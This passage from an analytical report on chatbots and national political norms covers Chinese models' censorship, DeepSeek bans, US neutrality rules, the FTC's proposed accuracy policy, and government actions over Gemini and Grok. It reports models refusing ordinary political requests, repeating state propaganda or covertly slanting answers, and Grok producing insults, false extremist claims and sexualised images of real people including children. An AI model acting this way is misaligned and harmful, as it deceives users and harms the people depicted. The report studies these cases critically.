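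Liu and colleagues clearly found that Chinese models are especially strict about political requests concerning China. American models show a weaker version of this pattern, which fits the Oversight Board's finding that several of them refuse requests for flyers against Xi. The results do not show that Chinese models are especially strict about politics in general. When the researchers compared political requests with other harmful ones, the Chinese models' extra strictness on politics could have been due to chance, and it disappeared when the two most permissive American models were left out.

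### From refusing to repeating the official position

Newer Chinese models tend to answer political questions, as the standard requires. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, October 2026) presents test results from the evaluation company Vals AI for current models. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely did. More often they endorsed the government's position, though some also criticised it. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited the United Nations and journalists, among others. In Ozerov's chart, MiMo V2.6 Pro, made by the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, sits between Google's Gemini 4 Argon and the French Mistral Large 4.

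The results also depended on how the models were tested, so a single score for "pro-China bias" can mislead. The Chinese models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, and this gap was wider than for the American models. The Chinese models generally became less favourable when told that they were working for a company in the United States, and when Ozerov ran them inside software for coding agents. Forcing yes-or-no answers changed some results substantially.

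The German company Aleph Alpha got a less favorable result when it tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, on 967 sensitive topics. It judged only 17% to 41% of their answers balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). In the rest, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen has "no memory of Tiananmen Square" and does not allow mentions of Winnie the Pooh, the cartoon bear that Xi's critics use to mock him.

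The US government has also measured how closely Chinese models follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. The absolute rates were low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* lists rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

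In December 2025, CAISI published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages. The model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions since September, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. Its 2026 evaluations of newer models don't include such scores. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro only for capability and cost, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking.

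CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China and wants other countries to buy American AI. When it published the DeepSeek results, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". American officials also decided which statements counted as misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. These are good reasons to distrust the exact scores, but weaker reasons to doubt their direction, because researchers outside the government also found that Chinese models are more favourable to Beijing, particularly in Chinese.

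Most of these tests asked about China, but in April 2026 CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava, asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 other countries, and about Taiwan. Asked about Australia's view of the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence on Australia, then turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten most sensitive topics, material about China replaced much or all of the expected answer in 24% of cases in English and 59% in Mandarin. GLM-5's rate was 8% in English and 62% in Mandarin, while Qwen 3.5's was about 14% in both. How often this happened depended more on the subject of the question than on whether the country was friendly to China.

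CAISI's much lower figure of 7% for Kimi in English measures something different. CAISI calculated how many party talking points a model agreed with, while CEIAS counted answers that drifted to the subject of China, on the topics where this happened most. CEIAS also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, some of which may add instructions. It asked each question only once per language and used a Claude model to score the answers. The results are a reasonable guide to what OpenRouter's users got that month, but a weaker guide to the models themselves, especially since underreportedchina's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes differences between Kimi's online and downloadable versions.

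### Bans on DeepSeek and the reasons given

Foreign governments began to restrict DeepSeek within weeks of the release of its R1 model in January 2025. Most of them gave data protection or security as the main reason:

| Place | Measure in 2025 | Main stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data (January) | Data protection |
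| Taiwan | The government barred public agencies from using DeepSeek (February) | Information security |
| Australia | The government banned DeepSeek from its own devices and systems (February) | National security |
| South Korea | The privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended (February to April) | Data protection |
| Germany | Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful (June) | Transfers of data to China |
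| Czech Republic | The government banned DeepSeek's products in public administration (July) | Cybersecurity |

None of these measures bars people from reading a model's answers about Taiwan. Australia's ban applies to government systems, so citizens can still use the chatbot at home. South Korea let downloads resume after DeepSeek changed how it handled personal data, which did not require changing its political answers. Data protection orders also do not cover most uses of an open-weight model. A company in Milan can run DeepSeek's model on its own servers without sending data to China, and its customers may still get Beijing's account of Xinjiang.

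Officials cite political content more in warnings about Chinese models than in bans on them. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the US House Select Committee on China, accuses DeepSeek of covertly manipulating answers to match Chinese Communist Party propaganda, sending Americans' data to China and copying American models. Estonia's foreign intelligence service warned in 2026 that DeepSeek "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda" when it discusses the country's security, according to CEPA, a think tank that studies European policy. *Guided Intelligence*, a study for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, says Europeans could receive Chinese government narratives from a chatbot without knowing that it runs on a Chinese model. The study regards this as a gap in the European Union's AI Act.

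Governments may prefer to cite data privacy when they restrict Chinese chatbots because they already have privacy laws and regulators to enforce them. A democracy that banned a chatbot for its political views would have to explain why it still let its citizens read the same views in a Chinese newspaper. The reason a government gives is therefore weak evidence of what its officials worry about.

### What downloads show

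Bans have not prevented Chinese models from spreading. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to an evaluation by CAISI. By then, Hugging Face, the largest such platform, had more modified versions of Chinese models than of models from leading American companies, according to iHLS's report on the same evaluation. But demand varied widely between models. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss.

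Other figures point to a decline. IANS, summarising an article in East Asia Forum, reports that DeepSeek's downloads fell from 171 million to 35 million and that consumers and companies abroad strongly prefer American models. The article attributes this partly to distrust of censorship. The fall in downloads alone can't establish that cause, since people may have switched to a better model or already had the one they wanted.

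Download counts don't measure the number of users either, since one company may download a model once and serve a million customers, while a student may download it five times and never use it. Developers also have non-political reasons to choose Chinese models. Anyone can alter the models, and they are often cheap and perform well. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. DW reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3 rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks.

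Wide adoption of Chinese models by developers is thus poor evidence that anyone approves of the models' political norms. Some developers put work into removing those norms, which suggests that they do not approve of them. Geologists using GeoGPT, a research chatbot built on Qwen, complained about possible censorship. Many customers cannot approve or disapprove of the norms because nobody has told them which model they are using.

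Developers can sometimes remove these norms from a model. According to *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026), DeepSeek's open-weight model gave researchers the answer that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. Another model, trained on its outputs, produced the answer that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". But the Swedish study found that developers struggled to remove the party's guidance from Chinese base models, and Ozerov found that Qwen's original political lean could return in modified versions. The norms that remain can also affect how a model handles local politics in other countries. A Ugandan chatbot built on Qwen softens criticism of Uganda's government, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*.

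It is just as hard to infer a government's approval from a model's adoption. The government may have no law that covers the model, or no way to stop people downloading it. China's government permits a chatbot at home only after testing its politics, but its 2023 measures don't cover services offered only to people abroad. A Chinese company could therefore sell a less restricted version in Nigeria without breaking those measures. But it may be cheaper to release the same model everywhere, in which case Nigerians get limits that neither their government nor the measures require.

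### Western ideas in Chinese models

Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models answer moral questions much as Americans do. They argue that these models carry Western ideas because they learned from much of the same text as American ones. Their argument challenges worries about Chinese norms abroad, which assume that Chinese models carry mainly Chinese norms.

There is some evidence that Chinese and Western models share training text. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek has acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its model may have learned from them indirectly. Chinese rules allow foreign training data if companies "reasonably" combine it with domestic data. Chinese state media also appears in the training data of American models. But developers do not publish how much of their training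 text comes from each source, so outsiders cannot confirm that Chinese models learned largely from Western sources.

Some norms that look Western in Chinese models may also be required by Chinese law. The security standard treats discrimination by sex, age, belief, ethnicity and health as risks that a model must avoid, much as American developers do. It does not list liberal advice on divorce or a child's choice of career as a risk, so a developer can leave what the model learned about those subjects unchanged and still pass.

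The counter-argument is strong for family life but weak for flyers, because training on Western text has not been enough to give models Western politics on the subjects that the standard covers. A model that had simply absorbed Western politics would not refuse 86% of requests about China while helping with most of the same requests about a foreign democracy. CEIAS found the official line in 81% of answers about Taiwan, including one from Qwen about the island's food. GLM's frank answer on human rights shows that a model can retain critical knowledge after training. Answers also change when a model is told that it works for an American company, which suggests that some models leave this knowledge out in some settings.

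## The United States' rules on political neutrality in AI

Since July 2025, the United States federal government has required political neutrality in the language models it buys. A year later, its consumer protection agency proposed treating some hidden political slants as deception. The government doesn't test a chatbot's politics before public release, as China's regulators do, and the First Amendment's protection of free speech would make such a test hard to defend in court. The companies that sell models to the US government also sell them in many other countries, so a US rule could affect what someone in Nairobi gets when she asks a chatbot for a flyer.

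### From Gemini's images to an executive order

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot often changed the race or sex of historical figures when people asked for pictures of them. Google soon suspended Gemini's generation of images of people. People could see that the pictures were wrong whatever their politics, which made the case very useful to those who accused AI companies of bias.

On 23 July 2025, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order's first example is Google's image generator, though the text does not name the company. According to the order, the model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because its training put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. The order cites two other cases. In one, a model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made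 them for other races. In the other, a model responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that developers have built on two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A truth-seeking model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admits uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. An ideologically neutral model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

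That exception is broad and lets a model write an argument against a wealth tax, for example, if an official asks for one. The order also lets vendors disclose a model's ideological judgements through its system prompt, specification or test results. A model with a declared slant could therefore comply with the neutrality principle, though it would still have to answer factual questions truthfully.

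The order covers only the government's own purchases, so private and foreign customers can still buy any model they like. It says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. If a vendor breaches the principles and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

### What vendors must disclose

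Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, supplied the details in December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum also known as M-26-04. He tells agencies to request four things from every vendor: its acceptable use policy; a document summarising the model's training, risks and test scores; guidance for users; and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

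Agencies can ask for more, particularly if the public will use the model. They may request system prompts, descriptions of filters and the results of the vendor's own tests for bias. Some of those tests use pairs of political prompts. A tester might request a speech praising a Democratic senator, then one praising a Republican, and compare the speeches.

One optional question may require vendors to disclose any training or development done outside the United States, which seems to cover foreign raters like those in Barcelona who judge answers for Apple. Another may require them to list any changes they made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government, which, read literally, includes the governments of American states. Vought does not forbid such changes, so a model adapted to German law is not automatically ineligible.

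Each agency decides whether a vendor's documents are sufficient, and the memo has no equivalent to China's pass marks for refusals. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supports the memo's stated aims but doubts that it will achieve them, because vendors evaluate themselves and complaints go to the vendor. She also objects that agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", when most large developers already had contracts. This gap is narrower than she suggests, since Vought wants the changes made before an agency uses an option to extend a contract. But some contracts are long, such as xAI's September 2025 agreement to supply Grok for 18 months.

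Grok is also Hickok's main example of weak enforcement. A coalition that included her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, complained to the budget office that Grok had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and talking points used by Holocaust deniers. The government kept expanding its use of Grok. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok writes that the administration had not imposed them by March 2026.

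### The Federal Trade Commission's theory of deception

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy for the whole market, based on the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. According to the law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC reasons that companies market AI systems as tools for solving problems, which implies that the systems give the best answers the technology allows. People trust these systems, and the FTC cites one developer's finding that users accept answers without further checking more than 90% of the time. Users can therefore reasonably expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise. A company that deliberately steers its model towards some other objective without telling users has probably deceived them,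 whatever its motive.

Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that errors caused by real technical limits do not violate Section 5 on their own, and that the FTC does not object to companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. A company can also avoid liability by giving clear and conspicuous notice that its system puts certain objectives ahead of users' requests. Boilerplate is unlikely to be enough, but the FTC gives little guidance on what would be.

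Under this theory, it would be easy to prosecute a company that advertises an all-purpose writing assistant but quietly trains it to write flyers against only one party's leaders. The refusals that the Oversight Board found would be much harder to prosecute, because nobody has shown that a developer intended them.

In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026), who advised the FTC's previous chair, argues that the proposal covers only what companies claim about their models, not what the models write. A company may therefore sell a progressive chatbot as long as it doesn't suggest the chatbot is something else. But the FTC treats ordinary marketing as an implied promise that answers will be free of ideology. In an earlier case, International Harvester, the commission declined to treat a company's silence alone as deceptive, because the concept of deception would then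 have almost no limits. Moriarty thinks the FTC's new theory comes close to the one it rejected in that case.

The proposal is also aimed at state law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's "truthful outputs". When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which required companies to guard against discrimination by algorithms. It wrote that the act "appears to coerce" companies into advancing the state's ideological objectives. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that, under the proposal, companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminating against particular groups may break federal law. Colorado had replaced the act before the FTC published its proposal. Moriarty also considers the argument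 about state law weak, because a company could have obeyed both governments by disclosing what it had done.

The FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) and took comments until 31 July. At the end of August, the government's official journal still listed it as proposed, with no effective date, and the FTC does not appear to have finalised it since. A policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) points out. Even a final version would mainly warn companies about the cases the FTC might bring.

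### Removing a slant or adding one

Supporters of the rules can cite evidence of a political slant. Every model The Economist tested in 2026 answered more like Joe Biden's voters than Trump's, and experiments have found that talking to a slanted model can shift people's politics. Customers cannot allow for a slant they have not been told about, and a government that used such a model to write to citizens or summarise evidence would spread one side's assumptions at public expense. On this view, the rules require developers to remove or disclose a hidden slant, without imposing an opinion on models.

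CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias* reports that America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, urged the FTC to adopt the policy "in full" and argued that no reasonable person who had seen the companies' advertising would expect overwhelmingly liberal positions from their AI models.

One weakness of this case is that both the order and the FTC proposal address deliberate choices. Much of a model's lean may come from its training text, or from raters whose politics nobody considered, and The Economist's results cannot separate these causes. Even perfect enforcement could leave most of the lean in place. The rules also miss the influence of foreign governments. Leah Siskind, a former Homeland Security AI official now at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told CyberScoop that the FTC was not addressing the disinformation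 models have absorbed. Waight and colleagues found that state media text influences American models in this way.

Critics reply that developers have no neutral model to go back to. In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) say that a pretrained model reflects patterns in language, not the truth about the world, and that turning it into a useful product always requires value choices. Whoever enforces neutrality must therefore decide which choices count as neutral. The order's text strongly suggests how they would decide, since it lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as parts of DEI and names no idea associated with the right.

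If an official asks a model whether unconscious bias affects hiring, a question on which researchers disagree, both principles favour an answer that sets out the disagreement. But a confident yes comes close to an idea the order condemns by name, while a confident no violates only the order's general wording. A vendor worried about its contract would therefore train its model harder against answering yes than against answering no, which would tilt the model towards no.

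The FTC's choice of examples adds to this suspicion. CyberScoop counted more than half a dozen footnotes that mention Anthropic, many of them as an example of bias. The commission ignored Elon Musk's public admissions that he intervened when Grok's answers upset him. Its only citation about Grok was an advertisement calling it "truth-seeking".

The constitutional objections come from both left and right. The three civil liberties groups rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that social media platforms express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts. The groups argue that developers make similar choices, and that the government may not correct what it sees as an imbalance in private speech. They ask readers to imagine an agency telling newspapers to drop an undisclosed slant or print a disclaimer the agency finds adequate.

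On the right, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) argues that no clear line separates fact from opinion, so an agency cannot police one without restricting the other. It considers the disclaimer a second violation because the disclaimer forces companies to speak. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Public Comment re* accepts the FTC's point that laws like Colorado's raise free-speech problems. But Cato's scholars, quoted by CyberScoop, call it "absurd" to judge a model's accuracy the way the FTC judges health claims for dietary supplements. The most common worry in the comments, across the political spectrum, was that this and later administrations could use the precedent to reshape models to suit themselves. The civil liberties groups suggest that a future commission could object to how a model treats climate science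 or vaccine safety.

The government has not issued a final statement, so its reply has to come from its existing documents. The reply is strong for federal purchases, because a government may choose what it buys, and even the three civil liberties groups concede that the order "may well be permissible" there. For the private market, the FTC answers that it polices promises to customers, applies the same test whatever a company's motive, and lets a company keep its slant if it discloses it.

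This second reply is weaker because it depends on the implied promise. If nearly all chatbot marketing implies freedom from ideology, every developer with values in its specification must change them or add a warning that the FTC considers prominent enough. Anthropic already publishes a constitution that describes its approach to ethics as "not fully neutral", but few users will have read it, and it is unclear whether the FTC would accept it as disclosure.

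### Whether any model has changed

The known changes to models' politics are hard to attribute to these rules. Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people more than a year before the order, and Musk's changes to Grok followed his own complaints about the model. The alleged change to Apple's rating guidelines, which Apple denies, is more plausibly linked to the rules, but a company might respond to a new president without waiting for his purchasing rules.

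The Economist's results suggest that the versions sold to the public still leaned left after the order, though one round of tests cannot show whether the lean had grown or shrunk. Federal agencies may be using different versions, but Hickok points out that the public cannot see what "government versions" vendors have supplied, or the results of any tests on them. The rules' effect on models' answers will remain unknown until someone puts the same political questions to a vendor's public and government versions, and to versions from before and after the order.

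### Selling American models abroad

The American government also wants other countries to build on American AI. In July 2025, the White House announced what became the American AI Exports Program, in the same action plan that rejected "woke AI". According to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, consortia of companies put together complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The government can then help the consortia with financing, give them preferential treatment on export licences, and introduce them to foreign governments.

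At least 51% of the hardware's value should be American, and the models should come from companies that Americans own and control. No consortium may use a Chinese open-weight model. The Commerce Department can make an exception for a "national champion" in its home country, so the French company Mistral could supply the model in a package for France. The conditions GPPi describes concern ownership, hardware and security, not what a model may write about a president or a king.

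The Commerce Department received 78 applications for its AI export programme by July 2026 and chose 33 consortia in November. The consortia, one of which includes the software company Salesforce, get priority in export reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"). *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reports that from 30 November companies could apply to pursue specific opportunities abroad. It is too early to know whether the programme will win any customers who would not have bought American models anyway.

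Reactions in Europe so far are mixed and mostly concern dependence on American technology. GPPi reports that concern about digital sovereignty has grown in Europe and among other American partners since the exports programme was announced. It links this concern to the American government's power to withhold technology, which the government used in 2026 to temporarily limit foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. But Germany and the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains, in June 2026, and companies such as Nokia, SAP and Siemens had shown interest in the exports programme. GPPi doesn't attribute any of these reactions to the neutrality rules. Pew's 2025 survey on trust in the United States to regulate AI can't measure the rules' effect either, because it came before M-26-04 and the FTC proposal.

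Analysts' predictions are also mainly about power and trade. GPPi expects Washington to use access to its best technology as a reward and a threat, and warns that Washington could demand purchases of American AI in return for concessions elsewhere. It also reports that some analysts have told the administration that a "buy American" message could hurt the programme. In the United States, *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) questions whether the programme achieves anything, rather than the politics of the models it sells. It argues that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue regardless.

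The neutrality rules could still affect foreign trust if developers find it cheaper to sell everyone the version they built for the US government. Neutrality between Democrats and Republicans does little to help a model decide what to write about Thailand's king. It may also carry an American dispute into countries with different political divisions. India's constitution allows the state to reserve public jobs for disadvantaged castes, so a model trained to treat such measures as partisan dogma would be taking a side there. A foreign ministry would also have reason to worry that the next US president might redefine neutrality partway through its contract.

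Most people in Zhang and colleagues' five-country survey wanted more traditional or security-minded answers than models typically gave. If the rules made American models less progressive, many people abroad could prefer their answers, even if they distrusted the government that asked for the change.

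## Governments that blocked or challenged foreign chatbots

Most bans on DeepSeek concerned data, but several governments have acted against American chatbots over text or images the chatbots produced. In 2024, India accused Google of breaking the law after Gemini linked India's prime minister with fascism. In 2025, a Turkish court blocked posts by Grok on X that insulted President Erdoğan. In 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the European Union took action over Grok's sexualised images of real people. People in very different political cultures condemn such images, so this last dispute seems to reflect a company's failure to meet a norm that most countries share rather than a clash between national norms.

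### India and Gemini's answer about Modi

In February 2024, about two months before a general election, an Indian journalist asked Gemini whether Narendra Modi was a fascist. According to the South China Morning Post, Gemini replied that Modi had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". Nover's *A warning from India* reports that Gemini cited the Hindu nationalism of Modi's party, its crackdown on dissent and its violence against religious minorities. The Wire summarised the reply as a yes, though Gemini had attributed the judgement to experts. Gemini gave vaguer answers to the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, so the complaint was partly about unequal treatment.

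Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, responded on X within 12 hours of a journalist tagging him. He called the answers "direct violations" of Rule 3(1)(b) of India's Intermediary Rules and of several provisions of the criminal code. According to Scroll.in's *‘IT Act violation’, says Union minister on Google AI tool’s reply*, the rule bars online intermediaries from hosting or publishing obscene or illegal material, among other things. The rule is an awkward fit for a chatbot because intermediaries normally carry what other people write, while Gemini had composed the answers itself. Chandrasekhar did not say in his post which parts of the answers were illegal or which criminal provisions they broke.

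Google replied that it had "worked quickly to address this issue" and that Gemini might be unreliable on current events and politics. In this public statement, Google neither defended nor withdrew the claim about Modi, and did not specify what it had changed or whether the change applied outside India. The government planned to send Google a formal notice, according to an Indian Express report cited in afaqs!'s *Centre to send notice to Google regarding Gemini's 'illegal' responses*. In early March, Chandrasekhar told the Indian press that Google had apologised to the government and called Gemini unreliable. The dispute appears to have ended without a court case.

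In March 2024 India's government sent AI platforms an advisory. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024), it told them not to permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections, and to report within 15 days on what they had done. The government replaced it with a milder version later that month. An advisory that prohibits "bias" without defining it gives a developer a strong reason to have its model avoid discussing politicians altogether, because refusing to discuss Modi is harder to call biased than any description of him.

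On 12 March, Google announced that it was restricting Gemini's answers to questions about elections in India, and it applied the same restriction in other countries holding elections. It had announced a similar plan for its chatbot in December 2023, so the Modi dispute can't have been the original cause.

### Turkey and Grok's insults to Erdoğan

Users on X can put questions to Grok's account, which answers in public posts. In July 2025 an update reportedly relaxed Grok's safety filters, and Turkish users who asked about political and religious figures got vulgar replies, according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses*. The replies targeted Erdoğan, the Prophet Muhammad and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. NUNS's *Turkish Court Orders Block on X’s Grok for Insulting Leaders* also names Erdoğan's mother as a target.

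The chief prosecutor in Ankara opened a criminal investigation and asked a court to block the material. Turkish law punishes insults to state figures and religious beliefs with up to four years in prison, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X's AI chatbot Grok*. On 9 July the Ankara 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace granted the request, making Turkey the first country to officially censor Grok, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025).

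Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the court blocked only some of Grok's content. Yaman Akdeniz, a law professor in Istanbul, put the number of blocked posts at about 50. Turks could still use the chatbot, although some reports described the order as a nationwide ban.

A second order, in September, targeted Grok's whole account on X. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reports that the court relied on Article 8/A of Law No. 5651, which allows blocking to protect national security and public order. This ground is far vaguer than insult. The court's name was not public. X had not carried out the order by 11 September, according to *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account* (Nazli, 2025).

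The Oversight Board's tests suggest that neither order made Grok refuse to criticise Erdoğan outside Turkey, since Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for flyers or limericks in March 2026. But the Board sent no requests from Turkey or through X, so its tests don't show how Grok's X account responds to users in Turkey. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which neither order concerned, refused most of the requests for flyers against Erdoğan. So court orders would be a poor guide to which models follow Turkish limits.

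### Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and ask it to undress them. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) reports about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks. Both figures average at least 200,000 images a day. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

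On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Its government said it was responding to a "serious violation of human rights and dignity" (Nangoy, 2026, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*). Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, suspended Grok the next day. It had already contacted X, and complained that X's replies of 7 and 9 January relied on users to report images and ignored the risks in the tool's design, according to Marketing-Interactive. The regulator wanted Grok to stop producing the images, whereas the usual remedy on social media is to remove a post after a complaint.

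X limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers and added safeguards against digitally undressing real people. Malaysia restored access to Grok after nearly two weeks. Indonesia followed around 1 February, after X committed in writing to specific steps against abuse. Alexander Sabar, a senior official at Indonesia's communications ministry, said the commitment was the basis for further evaluation, not the end of supervision, according to APSN (2026), a network that circulates news from the region. The ministry kept the option of suspending Grok again.

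Indonesia's block covered the whole chatbot. For about three weeks, Indonesians could not get Grok's help with a petition or a satirical poem because of other people's requests for pictures. But blocking Grok took much less time than the European Union's procedure.

### The European Union's investigation

The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened a formal investigation into X over Grok on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that had already applied to X for years. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. A platform must also send the Commission a separate risk assessment before it adds a feature that could greatly change those risks. The Commission is investigating whether X met these requirements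 for Grok, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026).

The law requires the company to look for foreseeable harms and do enough about them, but does not list answers that Grok is prohibited from giving. Vergnolle found that X published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. She argues that the reports should have covered every version of Grok, because each is either part of X or closely enough related to it. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

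The Commission can accept binding commitments from X, or it can find that X broke the law and fine it. By 3 December 2026, more than ten months after opening the case, it had done neither. Vergnolle asks what the law could achieve against more disputed content, such as disinformation, if it fails against material that hardly anyone doubts is illegal. Her question is fair, although a slow decision may survive a court challenge better than a quick one.

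Vergnolle also describes intense pressure from the US administration on European regulators to enforce the law less strictly. In September 2026, the US government announced that it would join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn a €120 million fine imposed on X in December 2025, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The fine concerned matters such as deceptive design and researchers' access to data, not Grok's images. Hickok reports that the US Defense Department offers Grok on a platform that more than 3 million people use.

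The EU has since passed a more direct rule. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), providers can't sell an AI system in the EU unless it has adequate safeguards against producing these, such as tools to detect abuse. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still available in the EU a day after the ban took effect. That was too early to judge the ban, but regulators will probably find it easier to influence X, which has staff and advertisers in Europe, than an anonymous website.

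ChatGPT may face similar scrutiny next. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classed it as large enough for the Digital Services Act's extra rules, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. The rules apply to ChatGPT as a service in its own right, whereas they applied to Grok only as part of X. The risks in Article 34 include harm to elections and civic debate, so OpenAI will have to assess ChatGPT's political answers as well as its images. Article 34 doesn't define a good political answer, so OpenAI and the Commission could disagree about what one is.

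### A clash of norms or a failure to meet a shared one

Google's model gave an answer about Modi that would be lawful and fairly ordinary in an American newspaper, while X's chatbot produced images of children that are illegal in the United States too. These cases suggest that a dispute is probably about different national norms if the developer's own country would tolerate the output if it concerned people there. Otherwise, the developer has probably failed to meet a norm that both countries share.

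The company's behaviour is a second clue. X promised to prevent sexual deepfakes rather than arguing that Indonesians should accept them. This clue is less reliable, though, because a company may also give way on an answer it believes is right. By Chandrasekhar's account, Google apologised to the Indian government over Gemini's answer, but that doesn't show it thought the answer was wrong.

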